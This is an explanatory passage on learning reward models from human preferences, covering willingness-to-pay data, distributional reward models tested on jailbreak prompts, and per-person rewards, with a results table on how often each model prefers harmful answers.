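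Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method can reliably find the model people like best from such comparisons alone. To measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, they collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for the better one. Training with these amounts prioritized the most important improvements and did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than training on comparisons alone.

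This is good evidence that comparisons leave out useful information, but it does not settle how to combine different people's preferences. How much someone will pay depends partly on how much money they have, so low-income students might offer less for information about grants even though they need it more. Ratings have a similar problem, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not fix a common unit for different people. People also have a reason to exaggerate. If the 60% who prefer A report a gain of 10 instead of 1, the average becomes +2 and A wins.

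Ratings are also less consistent than comparisons, as Christiano et al. and Ziegler et al. found. A simpler option is to keep comparisons and ask whether one response is much better or only slightly better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" answers because "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent in the retest. This gives a clearer signal but leaves out close decisions.

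### Learning a range of scores

Instead of one score, a reward model can learn a range of scores for each response. In one version of the method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a difference of 1 between the averages, the model predicts that 76% of people prefer A if both standard deviations are 1, but only 59% if both are 3. It can therefore explain close votes by disagreement as well as by similar quality.

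The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instructions each labeller had followed. The test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

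| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a version that gives a probability to each of several possible scores. Learning a range of scores helped only when the program judged each response by a score near the bottom of its range, because harmful answers scored high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. The model also detected the hidden context. In the version with μ and σ, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data and 77% with the harmlessness data, but only 53% with both. The test covered only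 how the reward models scored the answers they were given, and did not include training a chatbot on those models.

Using the low end of the range works well when disagreement signals danger. It may work badly for Pell Grants, where people disagree because the information is very valuable to a few and slightly annoying to the rest. A model with a symmetrical range would treat this disagreement as a risk of a very bad response and mention the grants even less. Comparisons also show little about the size of a loss. If 40% of people always reject A, the comparisons show that they disagree with the majority but not whether they lose 1 or 10.

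### A separate reward for each person

Giving the reward model each person's identity removes one source of hidden context. In the example with three groups and a majority cycle, each group would get its own scores, and the cycle would disappear. This suits a chatbot that talks to one user at a time. It requires more feedback from each person, although the model can share features across people, as in the robot study with similarity questions.

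A separate reward for each person helps only if that person has a stable preference. If someone rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, a personal model has no consistent score to fit. A model trained on ratings from someone who misunderstood the instructions will learn the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of their inconsistency, so developers cannot easily predict whose answers will be reliable.

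Many decisions also affect several people. A household robot has to choose one temperature for the living room, and a chatbot has to decide whether to give one user information that could harm another. The developers then have to combine the rewards of different people, but comparisons don't put those rewards on a common scale. In the example of answers A and B, a person who always chooses A and a person who always chooses B give equally strong evidence of their preferences, even if one gains 1 and the other loses 10, so the developers have to decide how much weight each person gets.
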